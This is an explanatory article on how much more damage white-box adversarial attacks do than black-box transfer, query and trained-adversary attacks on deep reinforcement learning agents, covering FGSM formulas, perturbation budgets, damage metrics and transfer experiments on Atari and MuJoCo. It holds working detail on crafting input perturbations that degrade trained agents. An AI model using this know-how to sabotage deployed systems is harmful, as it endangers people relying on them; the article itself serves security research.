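# How much more damage white-box attacks do than black-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents

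## What the attacker knows, what it may change, and how the gap is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, and over many rounds it shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network for that rule, and a change to the input that a person would not notice can flip a neural network's output.

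Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, showed that this weakness of image classifiers also affects agents that play Atari games. When they altered the screen images sent to a trained agent, its score fell. Such attacks have since become one of the most heavily studied threats to these agents, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

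How much damage an attack does depends partly on what the attacker knows. Someone with a copy of the network can compute a harmful change from its weights, the numbers set by training. Someone without a copy has to train a stand-in, imitate the agent from its behavior, or experiment on the agent. Papers call attacks that use the weights "white-box" and nearly all others "black-box". The difference in damage roughly measures how much keeping the weights secret protects against this kind of attack, but only if the two attackers differ in nothing else. They usually differ in other ways too, because "black-box" covers attackers with very different resources.

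### The agents and the benchmarks

The agent under attack is called the victim. It has finished training, and its weights stay fixed. Its performance is its return, the total reward it collects in one episode (one game, or one run of a simulated robot). Returns vary between episodes, so papers report averages. Huang and colleagues averaged over ten episodes for each result.

Four training algorithms recur, and Behzadan and Munir (2018) summarize all four in *The Faults in Our π*s*. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates each available action's Q-value, the reward the agent can expect from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. The other three train a network that outputs action probabilities directly. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs several learners in parallel, which update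 one shared set of weights, and uses an estimate of how good each state is to steady the learning. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far each update may move the policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is closely related to TRPO but gets more training out of each batch of experience.

Most experiments use one of two benchmarks. The Arcade Learning Environment runs Atari 2600 games such as Pong and Seaquest, and the agent plays from the screen. The network usually receives the last four frames in greyscale, shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, so each observation contains 28,224 numbers. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which jointed figures such as Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah learn to move. Their observations are short lists of positions and velocities, and their actions are continuous forces, so researchers often train these agents with PPO or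 DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for continuous actions.

### What the attacker may change

An observation perturbation slightly changes what the victim receives without changing the true state of the environment. In Pong, the ball's path stays the same, but the victim gets a slightly wrong picture of it, moves the paddle to the wrong place and loses the point. Huang and colleagues show a case in which the perturbation adds a fake ball below the real one.

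*WMAttack* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, states the usual rules. The attacker cannot change the environment's dynamics, the reward function, the victim's weights or its training data, so it can lower the return only by showing the victim false observations that change its actions. Other researchers study attackers who alter the physics, the agent's motor commands or the training process, but the damage those attackers do is weak evidence of how much knowing the weights helps an attacker who can change only observations.

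The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) limits the size of the change to each observation. Size needs a definition, and three are common:

- Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single number in the observation may move by more than the budget.
- Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares).
- Under the ℓ1 norm, the budget caps the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can spend everything on a few pixels.

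Huang and colleagues make the limits under the three norms comparable. For an observation with d numbers, they allow a change of size ε under ℓ∞, ε√d under ℓ2 and εd under ℓ1. These are the sizes, in each norm, of a change that moves every number by exactly ε. With ε = 0.001 on the Atari input, the ℓ∞ attacker may shift each pixel by a thousandth of the brightness range, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image. The ℓ2 attacker may make a change of length 0.168. The ℓ1 attacker may make changes that add up to about 28, enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white.

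Even with this scaling, the ℓ1 attacker has the most options. Every change that the ℓ∞ budget permits also fits the ℓ2 budget, and every change that the ℓ2 budget permits also fits the ℓ1 budget, but the reverse is not true. As expected, Huang and colleagues found that the ℓ1 attacker lowered scores the most at a given ε.

ε also means different things in different papers. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) omits the factor √d that Huang and colleagues include in their ℓ2 formula. On the Atari input, an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 therefore permits a change of length 0.01 in the first notation and 1.68 in the second. *WMAttack* states ε in pixel units. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies its limit to sensor values before any normalization, so the same number means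 different things in different environments. A budget can also limit how often the attacker acts. Behzadan and Munir describe a cap on the share of frames it may alter, and they cite an attack by Lin and colleagues that perturbed only a quarter of the observations and did as much damage as an attack on all of them. A comparison of two attackers can isolate the effect of knowledge only if both have the same limits on the size and frequency of their changes.

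### The fast gradient sign method

Most of the early experiments use one cheap recipe for finding a harmful perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it for image classifiers as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the label, and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign for each pixel and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

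The reason this works so well is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum w·x. If the attacker sets η = ε · sign(w), each of the n inputs pushes the output the same way, and the total shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. The largest change to any one pixel stays at ε while the effect grows with the number of pixels. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the recipe to carry over. (Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, which makes it a useful control.)

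Pong frames have no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assume that the victim plays well and treat its highest-weighted action, a*, as the right answer. The loss is −log y(a*), where y(a*) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. At each time step, the attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, shifts the pixels, and passes the altered frame to the victim.

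With DQN this breaks down. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its output is a hard choice: probability one on a single action and zero on the rest. A minute change to a pixel almost never alters that choice, the loss stays flat, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues get around this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1:

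y(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The loss becomes log Σ exp Q(x, a′) − Q(x, a*), which has a usable gradient, and raising it pushes the Q-value of the favored action down relative to the others. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax. The victim goes on taking the action with the highest Q-value.

This formula does not include reward. FGSM makes the victim's favored action less likely, but it does not plan ahead or search for the action that would lose the most points. An attacker with the weights can do better, for instance by taking many small gradient steps instead of one large one. A white-box result obtained with FGSM is therefore a lower bound on the damage such an attacker can do, and a gap measured using FGSM for both the white-box and black-box attacks applies only to FGSM.

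### What the attacker knows

"White-box" and "black-box" squeeze several separate questions into one. It helps to list the things an attacker might have:

- the victim's weights;
- its architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the network's layers;
- the training algorithm and its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate);
- the training environment, in which the attacker can train agents of its own;
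- the training data, meaning the actual experience that the victim learned from;
- the victim's outputs on inputs that the attacker chooses;
- the victim's behavior in normal operation, which the attacker can watch but not steer.

The list extends a table in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) that records whether each attack needs the architecture, the weights or queries to the victim. The environment deserves its own entry because reinforcement learning has no fixed training set, and an agent generates its data as it plays. Huang and colleagues point out that even the random starting weights affect which situations the agent meets. An attacker with the same simulator can produce similar but never identical experience.

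The entry on chosen inputs also covers a range of access. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by how much the target returns per query, from only a label to all the confidence scores. For an agent, the equivalent range is from only the chosen action to the Q-value of every action.

Five families of attack appear in the literature on agents. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation using the victim's own network. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate agent, the surrogate, on the same task, computes perturbations on it and feeds them to the victim, hoping that both networks fail in similar ways. An imitation attack also uses a surrogate, but one trained to copy the victim's recorded outputs or actions. A query-based attack uses no surrogate. Instead, the attacker makes small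 changes to the victim's input, records how the output changes, and estimates the gradient from the differences. A trained adversary is itself a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are perturbations and whose reward is the victim's losses.

| Attack | Weights | Architecture | Algorithm and hyperparameters | Training environment | Training data | Outputs on chosen inputs | Observed behavior |
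|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (FGSM) | needed | needed | no | no | no | follow from the weights | no |
| Transfer | no | known in some experiments | known in some experiments | needed | no | no | no |
| Imitation | no | known in some experiments | no | no | no | this or observed behavior | this or chosen inputs |
| Query-based | no | no | no | no | no | needed | no |
| Trained adversary | no | no | no | needed, or the live system | no | needed, over whole episodes | needed, including rewards |

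All five also need to intercept the observation, and nearly all need to read it before altering it.

Four papers use "black-box" for attackers with such different access that an average over their results would be meaningless. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, train an adversary that needs no gradients but plays against the victim repeatedly and learns from the resulting rewards. In He, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker cannot inspect the victim but can use the unattacked environment, for example to train a DQN agent as a substitute for an unknown PPO agent. The black-box attacker in the 2026 paper on robot controllers has only prerecorded demonstrations of the task, possibly by some other controller, and never queries the victim. *Constrained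 Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its attackers the least access. They cannot query the victim and have no access to actions, rewards, architecture, weights or the training environment, and one version cannot even read the observations it alters.

The entries in the table also can't be ranked so that each includes the ones before it. An attacker with the weights also has the architecture and can compute the victim's output on any input offline, so it can imitate every query-based attack without querying the victim. But the weights do not include a simulator or the reward. A trained adversary has both and can learn which mistakes lower the reward ten steps later, which one-step FGSM cannot. A "black-box" attack can therefore beat a "white-box" one because the two attackers differ in more than the weights, so such a result does not show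 that the weights are worthless.

### Measuring the damage

Raw returns do not compare across games. Losing 40 points is a catastrophe in Pong and barely visible in a game with scores in the thousands. The normalized return drop divides the loss by the most that the victim could lose:

D = (R_clean − R_attack) / (R_clean − R_min)

R_clean is the return without an attack, R_attack is the return under attack, and R_min is the lowest possible return in that environment. D is 0 when the attack doesn't change the return and 1 (or 100%) when it lowers the return to R_min. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) uses the same formula under the name "impact".

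Three comparisons follow from it:

- The gap is D_white − D_black, in percentage points.
- The retained share is D_black / D_white, the fraction of the white-box damage that survives without the weights.
- The noise-adjusted share is (D_black − D_noise) / (D_white − D_noise), where D_noise is the drop under random perturbations of the same size. It leaves out the damage that an attacker could do with no knowledge at all.

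An invented example, scored like Pong, shows how they behave. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the worst possible return is −21. Suppose the victim's return is 20 without an attack. An attack can then lower it by at most 41 points.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Return | Points lost | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Random noise | 15 | 5 | 12.2% |
| Black-box attack | 0 | 20 | 48.8% |
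| White-box attack | −20 | 40 | 97.6% |

The gap is 48.8 points and the retained share is 0.50. The noise-adjusted share is (20 − 5) / (40 − 5), or about 0.43, because noise alone does a quarter of the apparent black-box damage.

The calculation must include the floor because Pong scores can fall below zero. Dividing the loss by the clean score alone would give the white-box attack a drop of 40 / 20 = 200% and the black-box attack a drop of 100%. A 100% drop suggests total defeat, but a return of 0 in Pong means that the two sides scored equally. With the floor included, average scores of −20.8 and −21.0 in Korkmaz's Pong experiments correspond to impacts of 0.995 and 1.0.

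MuJoCo has no such floor on reward. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, earlier strong attacks made the simulated robots stop moving and left them with a small positive reward, less than a tenth of the normal amount. With R_min set to zero, that is a drop of over 90% and looks close to the limit. Their trained adversary then made the robots run the wrong way and collect a large negative reward, a drop of well over 100%. R_min cancels out of both shares. The retained share, for example, is (R_clean − R_black) / (R_clean − R_white), so researchers can compute it without knowing the worst case. The gap in percentage points does depend on R_min, so on MuJoCo it varies with the floor the researcher picks.

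The shares become unstable when the white-box attack does little damage. If it lowers the invented victim's score from 20 to 18 and the black-box attack lowers it to 19, the retained share is again 0.50, but the gap is 2.4 points and one or two lucky episodes could erase it. It is safer to report both the share and the gap, with the number of episodes.

None of these formulas corrects for unequal budgets. On the Atari game JamesBond, Korkmaz measured an impact of 0.451 for the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which uses the victim's Q-network to find the smallest change that flips its action. An adjustment of brightness and contrast, which requires no knowledge of the victim, had an impact of 0.913. The gap is −46 points, but the two attackers were not working to a common limit, because the brightness adjustment changes the whole image at once while the Carlini and Wagner attack minimizes the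 size of its change. The white-box figure also has a standard error of 0.231 over ten runs, so the difference is about two standard errors.

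## Why an attacker without the weights loses strength, and why episode scores can hide it

An attacker who runs FGSM on a surrogate moves some pixels in the wrong direction, because the surrogate's gradient differs from the victim's. A short calculation shows how much these mistakes weaken the attack at a single time step. Estimating their effect on the return requires a second model, because an episode has hundreds of steps and its return cannot fall below a minimum.

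### One time step

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the observation, so that gᵢ is the slope for pixel i. To first order, a small perturbation η raises the loss by η·g, which is each pixel's change times its slope, added up. White-box FGSM sets η = ε · sign(g). Every term is then positive, and the loss rises by

ε‖g‖₁ = ε Σ |gᵢ|

In this approximation no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget does better. An attacker without the weights takes the surrogate's gradient h at the same observation and sets η = ε · sign(h), which raises the victim's loss by ε g·sign(h). Dividing the second increase by the first gives the gradient-alignment ratio:

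ρ = g·sign(h) / ‖g‖₁

This ratio is the fraction of the white-box loss increase that the surrogate retains. The budget cancels out, and the magnitudes in h don't affect the ratio because FGSM uses only signs. A ratio of 1 means the surrogate is as good as the victim's own network. A negative ratio means the perturbation makes the victim more confident in the action it already prefers.

Take an observation with four inputs and g = (4, 1, −2, 1). The slopes add up to 8 in absolute value.

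| Direction in which the attacker moves the inputs | Loss increase, in units of ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| (+, +, −, +), from the victim's own gradient | 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8 | 1 |
| (+, −, −, +), from one surrogate | 4 − 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 0.75 |
| (−, +, −, +), from another surrogate | −4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 0 | 0 |

Each surrogate gets three of the four signs right, but one loses a quarter of the effect and the other loses all of it, because its one mistake is on the input with the steepest slope. The share of matching signs is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. The fraction of the effect that survives is ρ = 2A − 1, where A is the fraction of the total slope on inputs where the signs agree. A is 7/8 for the first surrogate and 4/8 for the second.

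Random signs mostly cancel out and give a ratio of zero on average. On the Atari input, with 28,224 numbers, the standard deviation around that zero would be 1/168, or about 0.6%, if all slopes were equally steep. (It is larger if a few pixels carry most of the slope.)

Since the loss increase is proportional to ε, an attacker with ratio ρ can also make up the shortfall with a budget 1/ρ times as large. That is about 1.33 times as large at ρ = 0.75 and 50 times as large at ρ = 0.02.

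A higher loss does no harm until the victim changes its action. Suppose a DQN victim with the gradient above switches actions once its loss has risen by 0.7. At ε = 0.1, the white-box attack raises the loss by 0.8 and changes the action, while the attack from the first surrogate raises it by only 0.6 and does not. At ε = 0.12, the increases are 0.96 and 0.72, so both attacks succeed. The surrogate attack produces 75% of the white-box loss increase at both values of ε, but its share of the white-box damage rises from none to all.

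### Gradient alignment in image classifiers

The most direct tests of this theory come from image and malware classifiers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same kind of ratio in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for perturbations under an ℓ2 limit, where the attacker moves along the gradient itself instead of its signs. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, so it is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones.

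They then tested whether the cosine predicts how strong a transfer attack is relative to a white-box attack. In one experiment, classifiers distinguished handwritten eights from nines. The victim and the surrogate trained on separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the victim. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularized version. Across all the pairs, the cosine had a statistically significant correlation with the victim's error rate under the transfer attack divided by its error rate under the white-box attack. A second experiment, on Android malware and with an ℓ1 limit, gave the same main findings.

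They also found that strongly regularized surrogates transferred better on average, because they learn smoother functions whose gradients depend less on the particular training sample. These surrogates did about as well when trained on only 20% of the data. An attacker therefore needed only a modest sample of similar data to attack these simple classifiers, so keeping them secret protected them very little.

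The cosine is only a relative measure, because the absolute loss increase also scales with the length of the victim's gradient. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019) use this in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* to explain why attacks can transfer well from network A to network B but badly from B to A. The angle between the two gradients is the same in both directions, but their lengths differ.

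A defender can influence the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the cosine of this angle almost perfectly predicted how well attacks transferred from one arrangement of the defense to another, which suggests that training networks to have perpendicular gradients could reduce transfer. According to *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), the upper bound on transfer falls when training settings make the victim less smooth and its gradient less similar to a surrogate's. But smoothness helps against query-based attacks, so a defender who tunes only against surrogates may make those attacks more effective.

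For large image networks, though, the measured cosines look far too small to explain how well attacks transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found average cosines between them of 0.01 to 0.04. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports similar cosines between surrogates and victims, 0.024 for a standard attack and 0.032 for an improved one. According to the theory, an attack using such a surrogate should keep only a few percent of the white-box loss increase. Yet when Liu and colleagues took one large step along a surrogate's gradient, they fooled the victim on 82% of the images, averaged over the twenty pairs of networks. The same step along the victim's own gradient fooled it on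 97%.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Part of the answer is that the white-box attacker had a far larger budget than it needed. Liu and colleagues measured perturbation size as the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Their large step had a size of about 23.5, while an iterative attack with the weights fooled every network on all 100 test images at sizes between 1.2 and 1.6. With a budget some fifteen to twenty times larger than necessary, an attack can lose most of its effect and still make the network misclassify the image.

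The same iterative attack at two sizes makes the point more clearly:

| Average size of the perturbation | White-box: images misclassified | Transfer: images misclassified, average of 20 pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 100% | 8% | 92 points |
| 22.5 to 23.8 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

The first experiment suggests that access to the weights accounts for nearly all of an attack's strength, but anyone who ran only the second would conclude that access adds little.

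Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, got a comparable result by deliberately degrading the gradient. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of its coordinates and randomized the other signs, which gives an average ρ of 0.2. One FGSM step at ε = 0.05 still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of the images. The paper is about attackers who estimate the gradient from queries, so a poor estimate is enough for them if the perturbation budget is large.

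Spare budget can't be the whole explanation. Random noise has no first-order effect on average, but it fooled the five networks on about 23% of the images at a size of 23.6, compared with less than 3% at a size of 4.9. Something besides the slope at the original image must matter at the larger size, most likely the decision boundaries. Liu and colleagues mapped them for one image, on a plane spanned by one network's gradient and a random direction, and found that the boundaries of all five networks lined up closely. Even moving backwards along the gradient, which at first makes the correct label more likely, reached a boundary much sooner than moving in the random direction. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, also found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, and that harmful perturbations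 fill a space of about 25 dimensions, a significant fraction of which two models share. Two networks can therefore fail on the same perturbed image even if their gradients at the clean image are almost perpendicular.

A larger perturbation doesn't always do more damage. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, increasing a perturbation along one network's gradient made a second network wrong, then right again, then wrong, in four separate intervals.

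Curvature also affects attacks that take many small steps. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed a large set of attacks on one network, ResNet-50, and applied them to others, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Three of them show how much the choice of attack matters:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 (weights known) | Success on VGG-16 (transfer) |
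|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% |
| GRA, a variant built for transfer | 97.5% | 84.6% |

Ten small steps follow the bends in ResNet-50's loss much better than one large step does, but those bends are partly specific to ResNet-50. The ten-step attack is twice as successful as the one-step attack (FGSM) when the attacker has the weights, but less successful when the attacker doesn't. The apparent gap between white-box and black-box success is −5 points with FGSM, 63 with the ten-step attack and 13 with GRA. These gaps don't isolate the effect of having the weights, because the white-box and black-box results come from different victim models. VGG-16 may be easier to fool, which would help explain the negative gap. Comparing the same attack with and without the weights also measures something different from comparing the best attack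 available to each side.

Attacks computed on a surrogate sometimes do more damage than attacks computed on the victim itself, although under the linear approximation they can at most do equal damage. Demontis and colleagues found this in some of their poisoning experiments, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and they cite similar findings for altered inputs. Their explanation is that a search on a smoother surrogate can get past local optima that trap a search on the victim's own loss.

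None of these percentages applies to Atari agents, which see small grey images and choose among a few actions. The same reasoning about budgets applies, though, and episodes make the problem worse.

### From one step to a whole episode

The simplest possible model of an episode has 200 steps and one kind of error, which is fatal. At each step the attack causes that error with probability p, independently of all other steps. The share of episodes that end in failure is

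F = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

The numbers in this example are invented, and real games are messier. Suppose the white-box attacker always causes errors at five times the black-box attacker's rate, and that a larger ε raises both rates.

| White-box error rate per step | Black-box error rate per step | White-box failures | Black-box failures | Gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 18.1% | 3.9% | 14.2 points | 0.22 |
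| 1% | 0.2% | 86.6% | 33.0% | 53.6 points | 0.38 |
| 5% | 1% | 100.0% | 86.6% | 13.4 points | 0.87 |
| 10% | 2% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 1.8 points | 0.98 |

Knowing the weights gives a fivefold advantage in every row, but the gap is 54 points in one row and 2 in another. When errors are rare, F is close to 200p, so the retained share comes out near the true 1/5, but both attackers do so little damage that the gap is small and hard to measure. When errors are common, both attackers ruin almost every episode. Further errors in a ruined episode do no more damage, so the score doesn't reflect the white-box attacker's extra strength. The gap in the second row is about the widest that a fivefold advantage can produce in this model.

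This saturation can affect most experiments with large budgets, because returns have a floor or something close to one. It might explain why Huang and colleagues found almost no gap between white-box and black-box results for their ℓ1 attacks, which did the most damage at a given ε.

How quickly a score saturates, and so how large a gap it shows between two attackers, depends on how the environment assigns reward. Suppose that the victim earns one point for every step it completes before the fatal error, much as a simulated robot earns reward until it falls over. At error rates of 10% and 2%, it completes an average of 9 and 48 steps out of 200. The normalized return drops are 95.5% and 75.9%, a gap of about 20 points, whereas counting failed episodes for the same errors gave a gap of 2. At error rates of 1% and 0.2%, return shows the smaller gap, 39 points compared with 54 for failed episodes.

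A gap at a single ε therefore can't show how much having the weights helps an attacker. Measuring that requires a curve of return against ε for each attacker, starting where the white-box attack barely lowers the return and continuing until it reaches the floor. A third curve, for random noise, shows where the budget is so large that knowledge no longer matters much. The first two curves show how many times more budget the black-box attacker needs to do the same damage, such as halving the return. The floor doesn't distort this comparison, and the ratio would be exactly 1/ρ if the linear approximation held throughout and ρ were constant.

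Liu and colleagues did something close to this for image classifiers. They increased each image's perturbation in small increments until it fooled both the surrogate and the victim, then plotted the distribution of the sizes needed. For one pair of networks, a perturbation of size 81 along the gradient, or 87 along its signs, was enough to fool both on every image. These sizes are very large on a scale of 255, and an experiment that used them would have found perfect transfer between the two networks.

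### What breaks the episode model

Many errors are recoverable. A Pong agent that misses a ball loses one point and plays on. If every error lowers the score by the same amount and the victim then carries on as before, the expected loss is proportional to the number of errors, and the black-box attacker does one fifth of the white-box damage at every budget until the victim is close to losing everything. Saturation still occurs, but later. Some errors don't affect the score, because one wrong move while the ball is far away leaves plenty of time to correct it. The attacker then needs several errors in a row, and a small difference in the error rate per step can become a large difference in points.

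The weakest assumption is that steps are independent. Successive Atari observations share three of their four frames, so an attack that fails at one step will often fail at the next. Suppose that the 200 steps behave like 20 blocks of ten, and that within a block the attack either works throughout or not at all. With error rates of 10% and 2% per block, the attackers now ruin 88% and 33% of episodes, a gap of 55 points compared with 2 for 200 independent steps. Correlation can therefore keep a gap visible at budgets where the simple model predicts that it will vanish. A mistake may also put the victim in a situation it rarely met in training, where it plays badly even without an attack. That raises the error rate for both attackers and probably makes saturation happen sooner.

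The model also treats all steps as equally worth attacking. An attacker who plans ahead, unlike one who uses one-step FGSM, can wait for steps where a wrong action loses a lot of reward, so ρ does not limit the damage they can do.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker of this kind on HalfCheetah and a second simulated robot, Walker2d. They trained a network to output perturbations that minimize the total reward of a collection of surrogate agents. The surrogates differed in their physics (21 versions), reward functions (five), action spaces (five), training algorithms (four) and network structures (four). On victims that weren't used in its training, the attack network sometimes lowered reward more than white-box attacks did. Two of the white-box baselines, FGSM and a multi-step version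 of it, used the victim's weights only to do as much harm as possible at the current step. Pan and colleagues instead attribute the result to the varied surrogates, which they say make the attack more stable. Whichever explanation is right, the two attackers differed in more than access to the weights, because the black-box one had trained against whole episodes.

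## Transfer experiments that withhold the weights and then the algorithm

To compare attackers who differ only in their access, Huang and colleagues ran FGSM within the same budget against the same set of victims in every condition and changed only the network that supplied the gradient. That network was the victim itself, another agent trained with the same algorithm, or an agent trained with a different algorithm. A drop in damage from one condition to the next should therefore reflect what the attacker no longer knows.

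### The Atari experiment of 2017

Huang and colleagues trained 60 agents to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five agents with DQN, five with A3C and five with TRPO, all from different random starting weights. They kept at most three agents per game and algorithm, and only those that performed within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. This left at most 36 agents to serve as victims and surrogates.

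| Condition | Source of the gradient | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Own weights | the victim | nothing that FGSM needs |
| Transfer across policies | an agent trained with the same algorithm from other starting weights | the victim's weights and the experience it learned from |
| Transfer across algorithms | an agent trained with one of the other two algorithms | the same, plus the algorithm and its hyperparameters |

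In both transfer conditions, only the victim plays the game. The attacker feeds each screen to the surrogate and runs FGSM against the surrogate's top-ranked action, which may differ from the victim's.

When the two networks rank different actions highest, the attacker suppresses an action that the victim was not going to take. This mistake adds to any difference between the gradients. It is probably most common in frames where several actions are about equally good, and in those frames a wrong action does little harm.

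With the victim's own weights, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C and TRPO agents, especially to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. (The algorithms did not get equal amounts of practice, though. The TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps, while the DQN agents trained for two days.)

Attacks transferred across policies did less damage than attacks that used the target's weights, and attacks transferred across algorithms did even less. But an attacker who knew neither the weights nor the algorithm could still lower scores significantly in most games, particularly at larger values of ε.

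Under the ℓ1 norm, however, transfer across algorithms was nearly as effective as having the weights for most combinations of game and algorithm. Saturation may be one reason, and the form of the perturbation another. An ℓ1 attacker changes only the few pixels with the steepest slopes, so the surrogate only has to match the victim on those pixels. In a game, they are likely to be the pixels around the ball or an enemy, which any competent player has to pay attention to. The fake ball that Huang and colleagues show in Pong fits this explanation, because it would mislead any network that tracks the ball, whatever algorithm trained it.

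If saturation explains the small gap, the gap should widen at budgets small enough that the ℓ1 attack with the weights does only moderate damage. If the attack instead works by drawing false objects, the gap should stay small at those budgets too.

### How much the Atari curves can support

Huang and colleagues published their transfer results as curves of return against ε, with no table of returns, so readers can see how the attackers rank but can't calculate an exact gap or retained share. The team also didn't test random perturbations of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the weakest attacker's damage required a surrogate.

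The number of agents behind each curve is small and uneven. Where three agents qualified for every algorithm, the three victims trained with one algorithm give six pairs for transfer across policies and 18 for transfer across algorithms. Some combinations of game and algorithm had only one qualifying agent, and the paper gives Seaquest with A3C as an example. Transfer across policies can't be tested there because it requires a second agent trained with the same algorithm. The curves for transfer across algorithms also pool results from different surrogate algorithms. For an A3C victim, they combine perturbations computed on TRPO agents with those computed on DQN agents, although TRPO may well resemble A3C more because both train action probabilities directly.

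The most important limit is that even in the hardest condition, "no knowledge of the training algorithm", the attacker knew the shape of the victim's network and the format of its input. All three algorithms used the same preprocessing and the same network architecture, with a convolutional layer of 16 filters, another of 32, and a layer of 256 hidden units. An attacker who also has to guess the architecture might do worse, but the experiment didn't test this. Xiao and colleagues later compared surrogates with the same and a different architecture on TORCS, a driving simulator.

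Within these limits, the design splits the total gap into two parts:

D_own − D_algorithm = (D_own − D_policy) + (D_policy − D_algorithm)

Each D is the normalized drop in return in one condition. D_own − D_policy is how much less damage the attack does when the attacker lacks the weights but still knows the algorithm, hyperparameters and architecture. D_policy − D_algorithm is the further reduction in damage when the attacker also doesn't know the algorithm and hyperparameters. Both differences are positive if the conditions follow the ordering that Huang and colleagues describe.

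Knowing the training algorithm helps only an attacker who lacks the weights, because FGSM on the victim's own network works the same whichever algorithm trained it. Such an attacker can use that knowledge only to build a better surrogate, and one who doesn't have it can train a surrogate with each likely algorithm. Huang and colleagues needed between a day and a half and two days to train a TRPO or A3C agent on one rented machine, so covering three algorithms would take a modest amount of computing time. They tested surrogates one at a time and never combined them, so their figure for transfer across algorithms may understate what an attacker could do with several.

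Withholding the algorithm can also make an attack take more effort instead of reducing its damage. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Fan and colleagues on attacks that target A2C (advantage actor-critic, a close relative of A3C). These attacks still markedly reduced the returns of agents trained with other algorithms, but they had to strike more often, which a comparison of final scores alone would not show.

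### Shared training data and a second DQN

In the Atari experiment, an attacker without the weights also lacks the training data, because every agent collects its own experience. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, separated the two by training a second DQN on the first one's experience memory, the store of past observations, actions and rewards that a DQN learns from. The two networks had similar architectures but started from different random weights and ended up with different ones.

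The game was a version of Pong written in Python, with three actions (up, down and stand still) and a simple programmed opponent. At regular intervals during training, Behzadan and Munir copied the first network and drew 100 observations at random from its memory. They tried to perturb each observation so that the network would switch from its best action to a randomly chosen other action. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes selected pixels according to their effect on a chosen output. JSMA succeeded every time. When they fed the perturbed observations to the second DQN, more than 70% of the perturbations from each method affected it too.

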